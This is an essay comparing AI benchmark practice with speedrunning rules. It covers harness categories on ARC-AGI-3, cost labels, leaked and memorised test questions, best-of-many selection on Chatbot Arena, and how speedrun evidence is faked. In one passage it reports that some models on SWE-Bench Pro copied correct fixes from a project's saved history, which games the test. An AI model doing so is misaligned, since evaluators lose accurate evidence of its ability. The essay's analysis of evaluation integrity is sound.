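ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026 and tested every model for the official leaderboard in the same plain harness, the software around the model. The Decoder reported that the foundation wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who built the harness. The foundation had some evidence that a harness could skew scores. With a handmade one, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness suited but 0% on an unfamiliar game.

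OpenAI thought the plain harness was unfair in a different way. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (29 July 2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol struggled with the games. After each move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and its own brief notes. Once this record passed 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part too. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and automatically summarized older material instead of deleting it, as it does in its own products, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

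Both sides had a reasonable case, and neither score was the model's "real" one. The foundation wanted a comparison under equal conditions, while OpenAI wanted to know how well its model plays with the memory customers get.

Five weeks later the foundation split the results, much as a speedrunning community might have done. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the new model's scores under two labels. The Standard harness is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features the developer designed for its model. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", it reached 96.7% with the adapter, well above its best Standard result.

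These harnesses are subcategories under speedrun.com's advice. The reasoning-effort setting is closer to a variable, because readers may well want to see all the levels in one table. Outsiders' harnesses go on a third board, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where most scores are self-reported and come from public games. Several entries there score 99% or more on ARC-AGI-3, which would be alarming if the boards shared one table.

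### Putting the cost beside the score

More tries and longer reasoning cost money, so cost is a rough way to compare methods that have little else in common. The community board lists a June 2024 system by Ryan Greenblatt that generated thousands of candidate programs for each task and scored 43.0% on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the benchmark, for $40,000. Six months later, Jeremy Berman's system scored 53.6% for $2,900. The improvement in score was modest, but the cost was more than 90% lower, which a ranking by score alone would not show.

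ARC Prize's main display, the *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, plots score against cost per task. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winning entry in the 2025 contest scored 24% at $0.20 per task. Under ARC Prize's testing policy, testers calculate costs from public retail prices, not a developer's internal costs, and report a single run without averaging. They leave extra tools such as code execution off unless the published configuration turns them on.

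The policy also caps each run at $10,000, but the foundation hasn't kept to that. All twelve costs it published for Astra are higher, from $17,332 to $49,791. There may be a good reason, since excluding the strongest models would make the leaderboard much less useful. But a budget category means little if some entrants can exceed the budget, so the foundation should either raise the limit or mark the exceptions.

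Cost is partly a result of the test, not just a budget set beforehand. In the Standard harness, Astra cost more with no reasoning ($49,791) than with the most reasoning ($26,098), probably because a model that hasn't understood a game keeps making moves. Comparisons with people depend on which costs are counted. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, but the figure would be 0.067 cents if it counted only the electricity equivalent of the energy their brains used. Retail prices also fall, so reported costs should include a date.

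### MLPerf's closed and open divisions

MLPerf, a set of benchmarks for the speed of AI hardware and software, has had separate divisions for fixed and free methods since 2018. A chip company that enters the closed division must use a specified model, or a mathematically equivalent one, and reach a set accuracy. For training benchmarks, the rules also restrict the training method. When one company's machine finishes faster, the difference should come from its chips and engineering, not from an easier model.

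The open division lets entrants change the model and the training method while working on the same task. A company with a better algorithm can show it there, but its result is no longer good evidence of whose chip is faster. MLPerf's closed division fixes the model to compare machines, much as ARC Prize uses the same Standard harness to compare models. Benchmark makers have to decide which part of the system they want to learn about before they draw up divisions.

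### The least a score should carry

A benchmark can't open a new division for every difference, but it can label each result with the model version, harness, tools, attempts and cost. Those five items would cover most of the disputes above. The labels for two of Astra's results, both at the highest reasoning effort, would look like this.

| | First result | Second result |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | GPT-6 Astra, max effort | GPT-6 Astra, max effort |
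| Harness | Standard | Provider Adapter |
| Tools | No added tools | No added tools |
| Attempts | One run | One run |
| Cost (September 2026) | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Score | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Only the harness differs among the conditions, so a reader can see where the extra 36 points came from. The model version has to include the reasoning effort and should identify something customers can use. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI revised one published score for GPT-5.6 Sol to a figure from a reasoning level that it doesn't sell. "Attempts" should cover the number of answers and how the tester chose among them, since pass@64 and a vote over 64 answers are very different claims. Listing these conditions wouldn't reveal whether a developer had privately tested many versions of the model and published the best result, so that needs other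 rules.

### If everyone comes first

Splitting a benchmark into categories can create so many rankings that almost any developer could find one to win. A benchmark with four harnesses, three sets of tools, three limits on attempts and three budgets could have 108. Speedrunning has the same problem, because anyone can invent a category and hold its record by being the only person to try it.

TASVideos limits most games to three standard categories: the fastest, fullest and smallest completion. If two are identical, they count as one. Runs with odd goals go into a class called Alternative, where a newer run can replace one whose goal is redundant, and the site warns authors against inventing goals to get a "free publication". Speedrun.com relies more on persuasion. It asks for category names that a player can understand at first glance and discourages invented ones such as Tutorial%. Its staff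 also don't want a leaderboard to change every time opinion shifts slightly, and say that a 51–49 vote may not be a clear consensus.

Runners can see how many people compete in a category, so a record with no challengers carries little prestige. Buyers of AI systems are less likely to check how a score was achieved, and a company's advertising won't encourage them to. The opening of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3 without naming the harness. Many news reports then compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web admits it made this comparison too, and points out that the like-for-like figures are 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a huge improvement. ARC Prize had labelled both of Astra's results correctly on the day of the launch, so labels on the leaderboard aren't enough if people drop them when they quote the score.

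Benchmark makers could borrow the idea of a main event by naming one default division before anyone enters. They could ask developers who advertise a score from another division to report their default-division score beside it. They could open further divisions only when several developers want to compete in them, as speedrunning communities usually do. They could also show the number of entrants next to each first-place result.

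Separate categories would sometimes produce two winners, which is fine if they won in different categories. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Standard results on ARC-AGI-3 with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%, while Astra had reached 100% with its adapter. A researcher comparing models under equal conditions would look at the Standard results, while a company planning to use OpenAI's memory features would care more about the adapter results.

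## Memorised levels and leaked test questions

Super Mario Bros. players who set records have usually practised the same few levels for years. Very little in the game is random, so an expert's times settle around a stable average, as *Speedrunning and path integrals* (2024) observes. Memorising the levels is a large part of the preparation and does not count against a record. By contrast, an AI model's score on a benchmark it has memorised is very weak evidence of how it would do on new tasks.

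Speedrunners sometimes want to test players on unfamiliar material too. In Minecraft, for example, players compete both on worlds they know by heart and on worlds they have never seen.

### Set seeds and random seeds

Minecraft takes place in a large world made of blocks. The game builds that world from a seed, a 64-bit number, and the same seed in the same version always produces the same terrain and buildings (*The Cost of a Real Grover Oracle*, 2026). In the main speedrun, players gather materials, find a portal and kill a dragon.

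Players in a set-seed run choose the world and can practise on it for months, while those in a random-seed run first see the world when the run begins and have to improvise. For the most popular group of game versions, the set-seed record is 1 minute 29 seconds, and the random-seed record, from July 2026, is 6 minutes 39 seconds. Memorisation explains only part of the gap, because set-seed players can also pick a world where everything they need is close together.

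The community's rulebook, *Minecraft: Java Edition Speedrunning Rules*, requires random-seed players to leave the seed box blank and forbids trying to learn the full seed during the run. Software can work out the seed from buildings and other features a player has seen, and a player who knew the seed could look up where everything else was. Anyone who passes off a set seed as a random one loses all their past and future runs, though they can appeal to have future runs accepted.

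The rules let players use general knowledge of the game. They can consult printed reference sheets and estimate the portal's location from a visible feature of the world, a trick called divine travel. A good random-seed player knows a great deal about how Minecraft builds worlds but hasn't seen this particular one before. Benchmark makers similarly want a model to solve mathematics problems with general knowledge rather than memorised answers.

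Other games have randomisers. The one for Ocarina of Time shuffles the locations of items, so a memorised route no longer works. Players can also race on a fresh seed. MCSR Ranked, a Minecraft modification for such races, gives two players separate copies of the same new world and evens out random events, such as the items they receive from trades.

### What a fresh world costs

Random-seed times depend heavily on luck. In PCGamesN's *A glimpse into the unpredictable world of Minecraft speedrunning* (2019), the Canadian runner Kye "Illumina" Riddell says he cares more about lowering his average than about the record. He compares the category to solving Rubik's cubes, where people enjoy a lucky record but take their averages more seriously.

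The leaderboard ranks best times, though, so players abandon unpromising worlds and start again. Suppose one world in 1,000 is good enough for a record. A player who tries 1,000 worlds has a 37% chance of never getting one (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), but after 5,000 worlds that chance falls below 1%. Patience and a fast computer therefore help a lot. One permitted modification prepares a queue of new worlds, which the rules limit to 30.

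Racing on a shared seed removes much of this luck, but the winning time means little outside that race, so MCSR Ranked rates players by whom they beat rather than by their times. A single seed can also be a poor test. *Seeding for Success* (2025) measured how much the seed alone affects who wins various tabletop games. The first player's win rate hardly changed from seed to seed in Connect 4, which involves no chance, but in two-player poker it covered nearly the whole range from 0 to 100%, so some deals decided the game by themselves.

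Benchmarks can average out luck more easily, because a model can answer hundreds of new questions in the time a player needs for a few worlds. Keeping scores comparable is harder, because a model may score lower than last month's only because this month's questions are more difficult.

### How test questions reach a model

Suppose a benchmark includes this question: a baker makes 48 rolls, sells three quarters of them and then bakes 10 more, so how many rolls are there now? The answer is 22.

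The simplest leak occurs when a developer trains a model on web pages that include the test question. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues report in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) that every major language model they had tested contained detailed information about standard test sets from Kaggle, Google's platform for AI competitions. In *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025), Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues cite an audit that hid answers in MMLU questions and found that GPT-4 filled in the missing text 57% of the time.

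Training on a close paraphrase is harder to detect. If the baker becomes a florist and the rolls become roses, a search for copied text finds nothing, but a model trained on many such versions has been trained to answer this question. Wohnig and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's Llama 4 benefited from paraphrases planted in its training data. Meta has denied training on test sets. No sharp line separates a paraphrase from ordinary practice, since anyone who learns arithmetic meets questions like the one about the rolls. Sculley and colleagues want test questions that aren't too similar to anything the model has seen, but they leave open how to measure similarity.

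A model can also look up the answer during the test if it is in the project's saved history or the task's own files. In June 2026 the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped a coding benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, from its index because some models had copied the correct fix from a project's saved history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Replacing it changed the order near the top of the index, where OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and passed Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73.

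Some lookups are harder to judge. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that models are allowed to search the web because the problems aren't public. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved one problem, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known the preprint existed. A human mathematician would have been delighted to find it, so the solution shows research skill, though not quite the skill the author meant to test.

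Finally, a developer with legitimate access to the questions, for instance because it paid for them, can benefit from them without training on them. Its researchers might test 20 versions of a model on the benchmark and continue with the best one, in which case the benchmark has still shaped the model.

### New problems to match the old

Statistical tests can detect some kinds of memorisation, but writing new questions is often more convincing. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing to AI developers, wrote new questions to compare with GSM8K, a public benchmark of school arithmetic. Their paper, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, introduced GSM1k, 1,205 problems that people wrote without help from AI. The new problems resembled the old ones in number of steps, size of answers and how often people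 solved them. A model that could really do the arithmetic should score about the same on both sets.

Some models scored as much as 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, though an early draft put the largest drop at 13. The Phi and Mistral families showed a gap at almost every size, while the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed little or none. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's text also tended to have larger gaps, which suggests partial memorisation. But the models with large gaps still solved many of the new problems, so they had learned some arithmetic.

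This design works only if the two sets are equally hard, because harder new problems would lower a model's score even if it hadn't memorised the old ones. GSM1k probably wasn't much harder, since the leading models' scores didn't drop as other models' did.

School arithmetic no longer distinguishes the best models from one another, so GSM1k's results are mainly of historical interest. Later evidence from coding reflected less well on the leading developers.

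### How SWE-bench Verified lost its standing

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. A model gets a description of a problem that the project's programmers have already fixed, and hidden tests check its repair. OpenAI released the set in August 2024 after experts had filtered an older version, and AI developers routinely quoted scores on it when launching new models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced in February that the company had stopped reporting scores on it.

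Progress had slowed by then, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), or about 16% of the whole benchmark. In 49 of the flawed tasks, the tests required details that the task description didn't specify. For example, one set of tests tried to import a function called "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the description.

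A good programmer would probably fail that task, but a model that remembered the project's own fix could pass it. The flawed tests therefore rewarded memorisation. A model that solved every task except the 82 flawed ones would score 83.6%, barely above the best score at the time, so further gains would increasingly have to come from tasks where memorisation helped.

OpenAI first noticed the problem when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. For one task, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorised the parameter from a later version of the software.

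OpenAI then had GPT-5 question a version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task, for up to 15 turns each. All three models reproduced the original fix or specific wording for some tasks, and Gemini did so for one task when given only its ID. This is good evidence that all three had been trained on part of the benchmark, but weaker evidence of how much that raised their scores. GPT-5 also had access to the answers and could have leaked hints in its questions, though OpenAI checked the strongest examples for this.

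OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation less than five months later. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review by AI agents with human supervision found 27.4% of the tasks broken, and a separate review by engineers found 34.1%. Even if the lower figure is right, only 72.6% of the tasks were sound, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed some broken ones. Some of the broken tests were too lenient, which may explain some of those passes, and lucky guesses and memory could explain the rest.

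### Who had seen FrontierMath

Epoch AI tried to avoid such leaks by keeping FrontierMath's problems off the web. When it announced the benchmark in November 2024, many people assumed no AI company could see the questions. The mathematicians who wrote them had signed confidentiality agreements and couldn't discuss the problems by email.

On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that it scored about 25% on FrontierMath. The same day, Epoch publicly acknowledged OpenAI's support for the first time. A post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many contributors had not known about the funding.

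Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except for a 50-problem holdout set, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose any of this, and an Epoch staff member apologised in the LessWrong discussion for not negotiating harder. He added that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material.

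Commenters replied that OpenAI could keep a promise not to train on the problems and still test experimental models on them as often as it liked, which its competitors couldn't do. Epoch's lead mathematician believed the o3 score was genuine but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it yet, because the holdout set wasn't finished.

Tests of later models on Tier 4, which contains FrontierMath's hardest problems, provided some evidence. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* compared GPT-5.2 Pro's results on problems whose solutions OpenAI had with its results on problems Epoch had held back. Epoch later made the same comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro.

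| Model and problems | Solved, where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved, where Epoch held them back |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, both models did better on the problems OpenAI had not seen, the opposite of what memorisation would produce. On the easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro did 10 points better on problems whose solutions OpenAI had. The standard error of that difference is about 7.6 points, so it could easily be chance. With only 53 problems held back, the gap would have to reach about 15 points to be clear evidence of an advantage. These results count against wholesale memorisation, but they can't exclude a modest benefit from access.

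By September 2026, OpenAI's access to problems could no longer explain much of its performance on Tier 4. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the revised version, so the model must have solved nearly all the held-back problems too.

### Secret, fresh and generated questions

Keeping questions private prevents the most obvious leaks but also hides mistakes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a revision in June 2026, 19 months after launch, addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems. Outsiders could do little to find these errors. By contrast, the public could inspect SWE-Bench Pro, and one person's audit of the entire set, included in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15–24% of its tasks unsolvable. Benchmark makers can compromise by publishing half of the questions and comparing each model's scores on the two halves, as the FACTS Grounding leaderboard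 does. A much higher score on the public half suggests contamination.

Benchmark makers can be more open if they refresh their questions, because they can publish the ones they have replaced. LiveBench takes material from recent news and research papers and keeps its newest questions private. OpenAI similarly tested Astra on software vulnerabilities from the previous three months, because older ones might have been in its training data.

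The drawback, which random-seed runners also face, is that no two rounds are equally hard. Wohnig and colleagues propose replacing only a fixed fraction of the questions each round, so that each round shares some questions with the last. If a model then scores 70% on the retained questions and 60% on the new ones, the new ones may be harder, or the retained ones may have leaked. Testing an older model that finished training before either batch existed would help distinguish these explanations. If it shows the same 10-point gap, the new questions are probably harder.

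Software can generate new questions without limit, much as a randomiser produces new versions of a game. It could change the baker's 48 rolls to 60 and the three quarters to two thirds. But a model can learn the template, and the generator itself may leak information. In a Kaggle contest that Sculley and colleagues describe, the organisers shuffled two batches of data with the same seed, and teams discovered that the order of one helped them predict the other. Expertise in a benchmark's question generator is useful only if real problems resemble the generated ones, whereas knowing how Minecraft generates worlds is a legitimate part of playing the game.

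One-off contests can go further by using questions whose answers don't exist yet. In the CAFA 5 contest, 1,625 teams predicted protein functions that laboratories had not yet established. The Konwinski Prize did something similar with tasks like SWE-bench's. Teams submitted coding models, which the organisers froze for three months and then tested on bug reports that had appeared in the meantime. This prevents contamination about as well as anything can, but by the end of the three months people may be more interested in newer models.

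### When to count a test as leaked

Sculley and colleagues, who work or used to work at Kaggle, argue that contests should be the standard for the whole field. They propose counting a test as leaked as soon as someone shares it online or sends it to a model over a network. Most leading models run on their developers' servers, so a tester has to send the questions there. A developer can promise not to store them, but everyone who handles the data then has to keep that promise without error. Under their rule, even FrontierMath's held-back problems have leaked, because Epoch tested GPT-5.2 Pro on Tier 4 by entering the problems on the ChatGPT website.

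If a test can be used only once, other researchers can't repeat the result, and next year's models can't take the same test. Sculley and colleagues accept this and would make the procedure repeatable instead of the questions. Many teams would face the same new tasks at the same time, as in a Minecraft race, and Kaggle could run their models on its own machines without a network connection. That would suit models that anyone can download, but companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would have to hand over models that they guard closely.

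The rule is a sensible guide to what outsiders can verify, but it is too strict as a description of what has gone wrong. Sending a question without its answer gives away much less than publishing both, and the FrontierMath comparison showed no clear advantage even on problems whose solutions OpenAI had. Discarding every test after one use would also make progress harder to measure. Testers could partly make up for this by running last year's best model alongside the new models on each new test, for as long as its developer keeps it available.

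Epoch has also built a benchmark from unsolved mathematics problems. A model can't have memorised the solutions, and solving a problem is an achievement in itself, like a speedrunning record. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Epoch retires each problem once an AI system or a person solves it, so it doesn't report percentage scores. It dropped one problem during development because human mathematicians had published a solution.

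## Publishing only the best of many attempts

Fresh, private questions make memorisation harder, but a developer can still test many versions of a model on them and publish only the best score. Speedrunners similarly make many attempts and submit only their best, and their communities accept this.

### Why runners can reset

In April 2021 Niftski became the first person to finish Super Mario Bros. in under 4 minutes 55 seconds, with a time of 4:54.948 (Game Informer, *Niftski Breaks The Super Mario Bros. Speedrun Record With A Perfect Run*, 2021). According to the YouTuber Bismuth, thousands of record attempts at this game end before the flagpole on the first level. The player makes a small mistake, resets the game and starts again. GamesRadar+'s *It took 490 days, but the Super Mario Bros speedrun world record* reports that one of Niftski's later records came 490 days after the previous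 one and was four frames faster.

Failed attempts don't count against a record, because the record shows only that the player once finished the game in that time. Everyone knows that players reset, and the others on the leaderboard do it too. In 2025 the company Wyrmwood offered $5,000 to whoever held first place on 1 January 2026, with no limit on attempts. Niftski returned to the category that October, tied the record on the second run of the first day and beat it two hours later, according to GamesRadar+'s *Super Mario Bros speedrun legend returns to the most competitive category*. The new time would have counted the same after 10,000 runs. The number of attempts matters mainly when someone uses a run's luck as evidence of cheating, as investigators did with the Minecraft player Dream.

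In a tournament, the schedule sets the number of attempts. A Counter-Strike team in a best-of-three match can't play nine maps and submit its best two. The result is therefore better evidence of how well the team usually plays, and people want to know the same about an AI model.

### How much luck adds

Suppose a developer tests several variants of a model, all with a true rating of 1,300 points. Each measured rating includes a normally distributed random error with standard deviation s. The developer publishes only the highest measured rating.

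With two variants, the higher rating equals the average of the two ratings plus half the gap between them. The average is right in the long run, but the gap between two independent errors, each with standard deviation s, averages 2s/√π, or about 1.13s. The published rating is therefore too high by about 0.56s on average.

For N variants, the chance that every error is below x standard deviations is Φ(x)ᴺ, where Φ(x) is the chance for one. The average of the largest error is s times

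c(N) = ∫ x · N · φ(x) · Φ(x)ᴺ⁻¹ dx,

where φ is the bell curve and the integral runs over all x. The factor grows quickly at first and then slowly.

| Variants tested | Factor c(N) | Average overstatement if s = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 5.6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 points |
| 27 | 2.0 | 20 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 points |

A developer that tested 27 equally good variants and published only the highest rating would report about 1,320. A rival whose only model has a true rating of 1,310 would usually rank lower, through luck alone.

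A developer that makes 27 attempts and publishes only the best score can beat a rival that has a better model but made only one attempt, because the developer had more chances to be lucky. In *Even good leaderboards may not be useful, because they are gamed*, Reiter compares this to running an experiment with 1,000 random seeds and reporting only the best result.

Variants usually differ in real quality too. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of t, their measured ratings have a standard deviation of √(s² + t²), and luck accounts for s²/(s² + t²) of the winner's lead over the average variant. With s = 10, t = 20 and 27 variants, the winner's measured rating is about 45 points above the average, of which 9 points are due to luck and 36 are real. The published score is closer to the truth than it was with identical variants, but the developer gains more from testing because it also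 finds a better model.

The formula assumes independent errors. Variants that answer the same fixed questions share some of their luck, so the overstatement is smaller there.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by visitors' votes. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Arena turns these votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from wins and losses. A model with a 400-point lead is expected to win about 91% of the time, and one with a 10-point lead about 51.4%.

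*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) examined data on about two million battles, 243 models and 42 developers. Arena's released data left out private tests, so the researchers also collected 5,864 battles from the website between January and March 2025. They asked the unnamed models to identify themselves, which also made Arena discard the votes from those battles.

Developers on Chatbot Arena could test several variants of a model privately, see their ratings and publish only the highest. "The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 study of the site, identified 64 private models. It attributed 27 on the main leaderboard and 16 on the image leaderboard to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. It attributed ten to Google and found none from universities.

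Models don't always identify their maker correctly. Some of Arena's experimental models identified themselves as ChatGPT, and the researchers had to correct the attribution. But Meta's variants named Meta or Llama fairly consistently, so their count is probably about right, though it may be too low because the researchers sampled only about 150 battles a day.

### Two copies of the same model

The researchers then ran their own private tests on models from Cohere, a developer that also competes on Arena. They submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them.

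Each score had a margin of about 20 points either way. If those were the usual 95% intervals, the standard error s was about 10, and two identical models should differ by 11 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. Arena correctly pointed out that the intervals overlapped, but a developer that published only the higher score would still have gained several places by chance.

In a second test, two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, both candidates for release, scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. The 38-point gap is a little over twice its standard error, so some of it probably reflects a real preference among voters.

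### More tests, more data

Private testing also gives developers prompts from Arena's visitors, which they can use to improve their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. On their busiest days, a Google model and an OpenAI model each appeared in about 34% of the sampled battles, compared with 3.3% for the startup Reka.

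Last month's prompts are useful because visitors repeat themselves. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To see how much such data could help, the researchers trained three versions of a model with different amounts of it and compared each with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from Arena.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
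|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU's general-knowledge questions fell slightly. Arena fairly objected that an AI model judged the ArenaHard answers, so the experiment didn't measure human votes. ArenaHard's rankings do correlate closely with Arena's, though, and the experiment still shows that a model can get much better at Arena-style prompts without getting better at everything.

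Singh and colleagues also found that 205 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, though Arena listed only 47 as retired. Models with downloadable weights were affected more often. In a simulation with four models, removing one halfway through changed the ranking of the others, because the mix of prompts had changed and the removed model was not tested on the new ones.

### Arena's reply

Arena answered that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit variants if there was capacity. It had tested nine for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI, though Singh and colleagues say that Cohere had never submitted private variants before their own experiments. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* also advertised more than 300 pre-release tests, but the leaderboard didn't show how many variants a developer had tested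 to get each score.

The sharpest disagreement was over the size of the effect. One version of the paper gives a simulated gain of about 50 points from 20 variants in its main text, but 100 points from ten variants in a summary. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that such figures depend almost entirely on how much the researchers assumed the variants differed. Arena simulated identical models and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

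The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Singh and colleagues calculate that 3,000 votes give a standard error of about 6.3 points. Multiplying by 2.25, the factor for 50 variants, gives an expected gain from chance of 14 points, close to Arena's 11. Nearly all of any larger gain must come from real differences between variants, and Arena says that "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job".

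Publishing only the best variant's rating is reasonable if the developer releases that variant. But the rating measures what Arena's visitors like, and a developer that tests 27 variants has 27 chances to find one that suits their tastes. That variant's higher rating may be real on Arena and still be weak evidence of how useful the model is elsewhere.

Arena also argued that the bias disappears as new votes arrive, which is true, but it happens slowly if the old votes stay in the calculation. After 3,000 votes from the private test and 2,000 new ones, roughly three fifths of the original overstatement remains. Reducing it to a tenth of the original would take about 27,000 new votes in total.

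### The Llama 4 version nobody could download

A separate dispute began in April 2025, when Meta promoted Llama 4 with the Arena score of a version it hadn't released. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that this "experimental" Maverick model had been customised to appeal to human voters and that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard.

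The votes were genuine and Meta's score may have been accurate, but the score belonged to a different model from the one people could use. This problem is separate from picking the best of many privately tested variants, because it would have arisen even if Meta had tested only one.

### The rules in 2026

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, addresses the Llama 4 problem by requiring a developer that wants a score before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the released model differs, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. The version online in October, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules.

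Arena has done less about repeated testing. Developers may still test multiple variants, with no fixed limit, and Arena shares the results with them privately. Since September 2025, if a model was first tested anonymously, Arena has marked its score as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after release. Arena originally promised this only for developers testing more than ten models in parallel, with a threshold of 2,000 new votes. The current rule covers more models but has no stated threshold.

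### Four possible remedies

Developers could register their tests beforehand, as medical researchers register trials so that they can't quietly drop the failures. If a leaderboard showed that the winner was one of 27 registered variants and s was 10, readers would know that luck could account for about 20 points on average. But they couldn't just subtract 20, because luck would account for only 9 in the example where the variants differed in quality. Registration also needs enforcement. Wohnig and colleagues propose running tests in a sealed environment that logs and signs every input and output, which would make unregistered attempts on the official test much harder to hide.

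Singh and colleagues want a strict limit on variants per developer, but it would have to be very low to remove much of the bias. Cutting 27 variants to ten reduces the overstatement only from 20 points to 15, while a limit of two brings it below 6. A limit would do more for fairness between developers, because a large company could no longer try 27 variants when a small one tries only one, and it would have less extra data.

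Publishing every score, which Singh and colleagues also recommend, would let readers see whether the winner scored well above the other variants or only slightly above them. Developers might object to revealing unreleased products, and Arena's policy is to publish scores only for models the public can use. Arena could instead publish the number of variants and list their scores under codenames. Developers would probably still advertise only the highest score.

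Testing the winner again is the best way to correct for luck. The developer chooses a variant using one set of votes, and the leaderboard calculates its score from another. If all 27 variants have a true rating of 1,300, the winner's first score averages 1,320 but its second averages 1,300. The second score has to count even if it is lower, or the developer could keep repeating the test. On a benchmark with fixed questions, the second test also needs new questions, since a variant that happened to suit the old ones would probably do well on them again.

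A new test on Arena doesn't remove an advantage that comes from suiting the site's visitors, because the new voters are likely to have similar tastes. Detecting that advantage requires a different kind of test, such as MMLU, which the training experiment used.

Arena already has part of this system. Once it starts testing a public model, it doesn't let the developer stop the test, and it publishes the score. It could also exclude pre-release votes from that score and state how many variants the developer tried. Recalculating a score from recent votes is clearly practical, because Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that on 12 July 2026 Arena updated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards to count only votes from 1 July onwards.

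## The evidence a submission must carry

Arena collects the votes behind its ratings, so it doesn't have to rely on a developer's own figures. Many other benchmark results come from tests that developers ran on their own computers. Speedrun moderators likewise nearly always have to rely on the evidence runners submit, because runners play at home.

### Three places to fake a run

*Tracer* (Yoo and Kim, 2025) sorts the known ways of faking a run by whether the deception happens in the physical world of the player and the room, in the interface (controllers, screens and recordings), or in the game's software.

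Unedited footage can still hide cheating in a player's physical setup. In one such case, investigators concluded that a Monster Hunter streamer who claimed to be playing blindfolded could see the game on a third screen outside the camera's view. She kept looking up to follow the monster's head, and she aimed by hand instead of using the automatic aiming that blindfolded players normally depend on.

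In 2022 a player called EpicSeastar submitted record-level runs of Jump King, a game about climbing a tower, that he had spliced together from separate attempts. He altered the on-screen display of his keypresses to match the edited video, added a separate track of keyboard noise and acted surprised at the end. Reviewers who checked the video frame by frame noticed jitter in the background and jumps with the wrong momentum.

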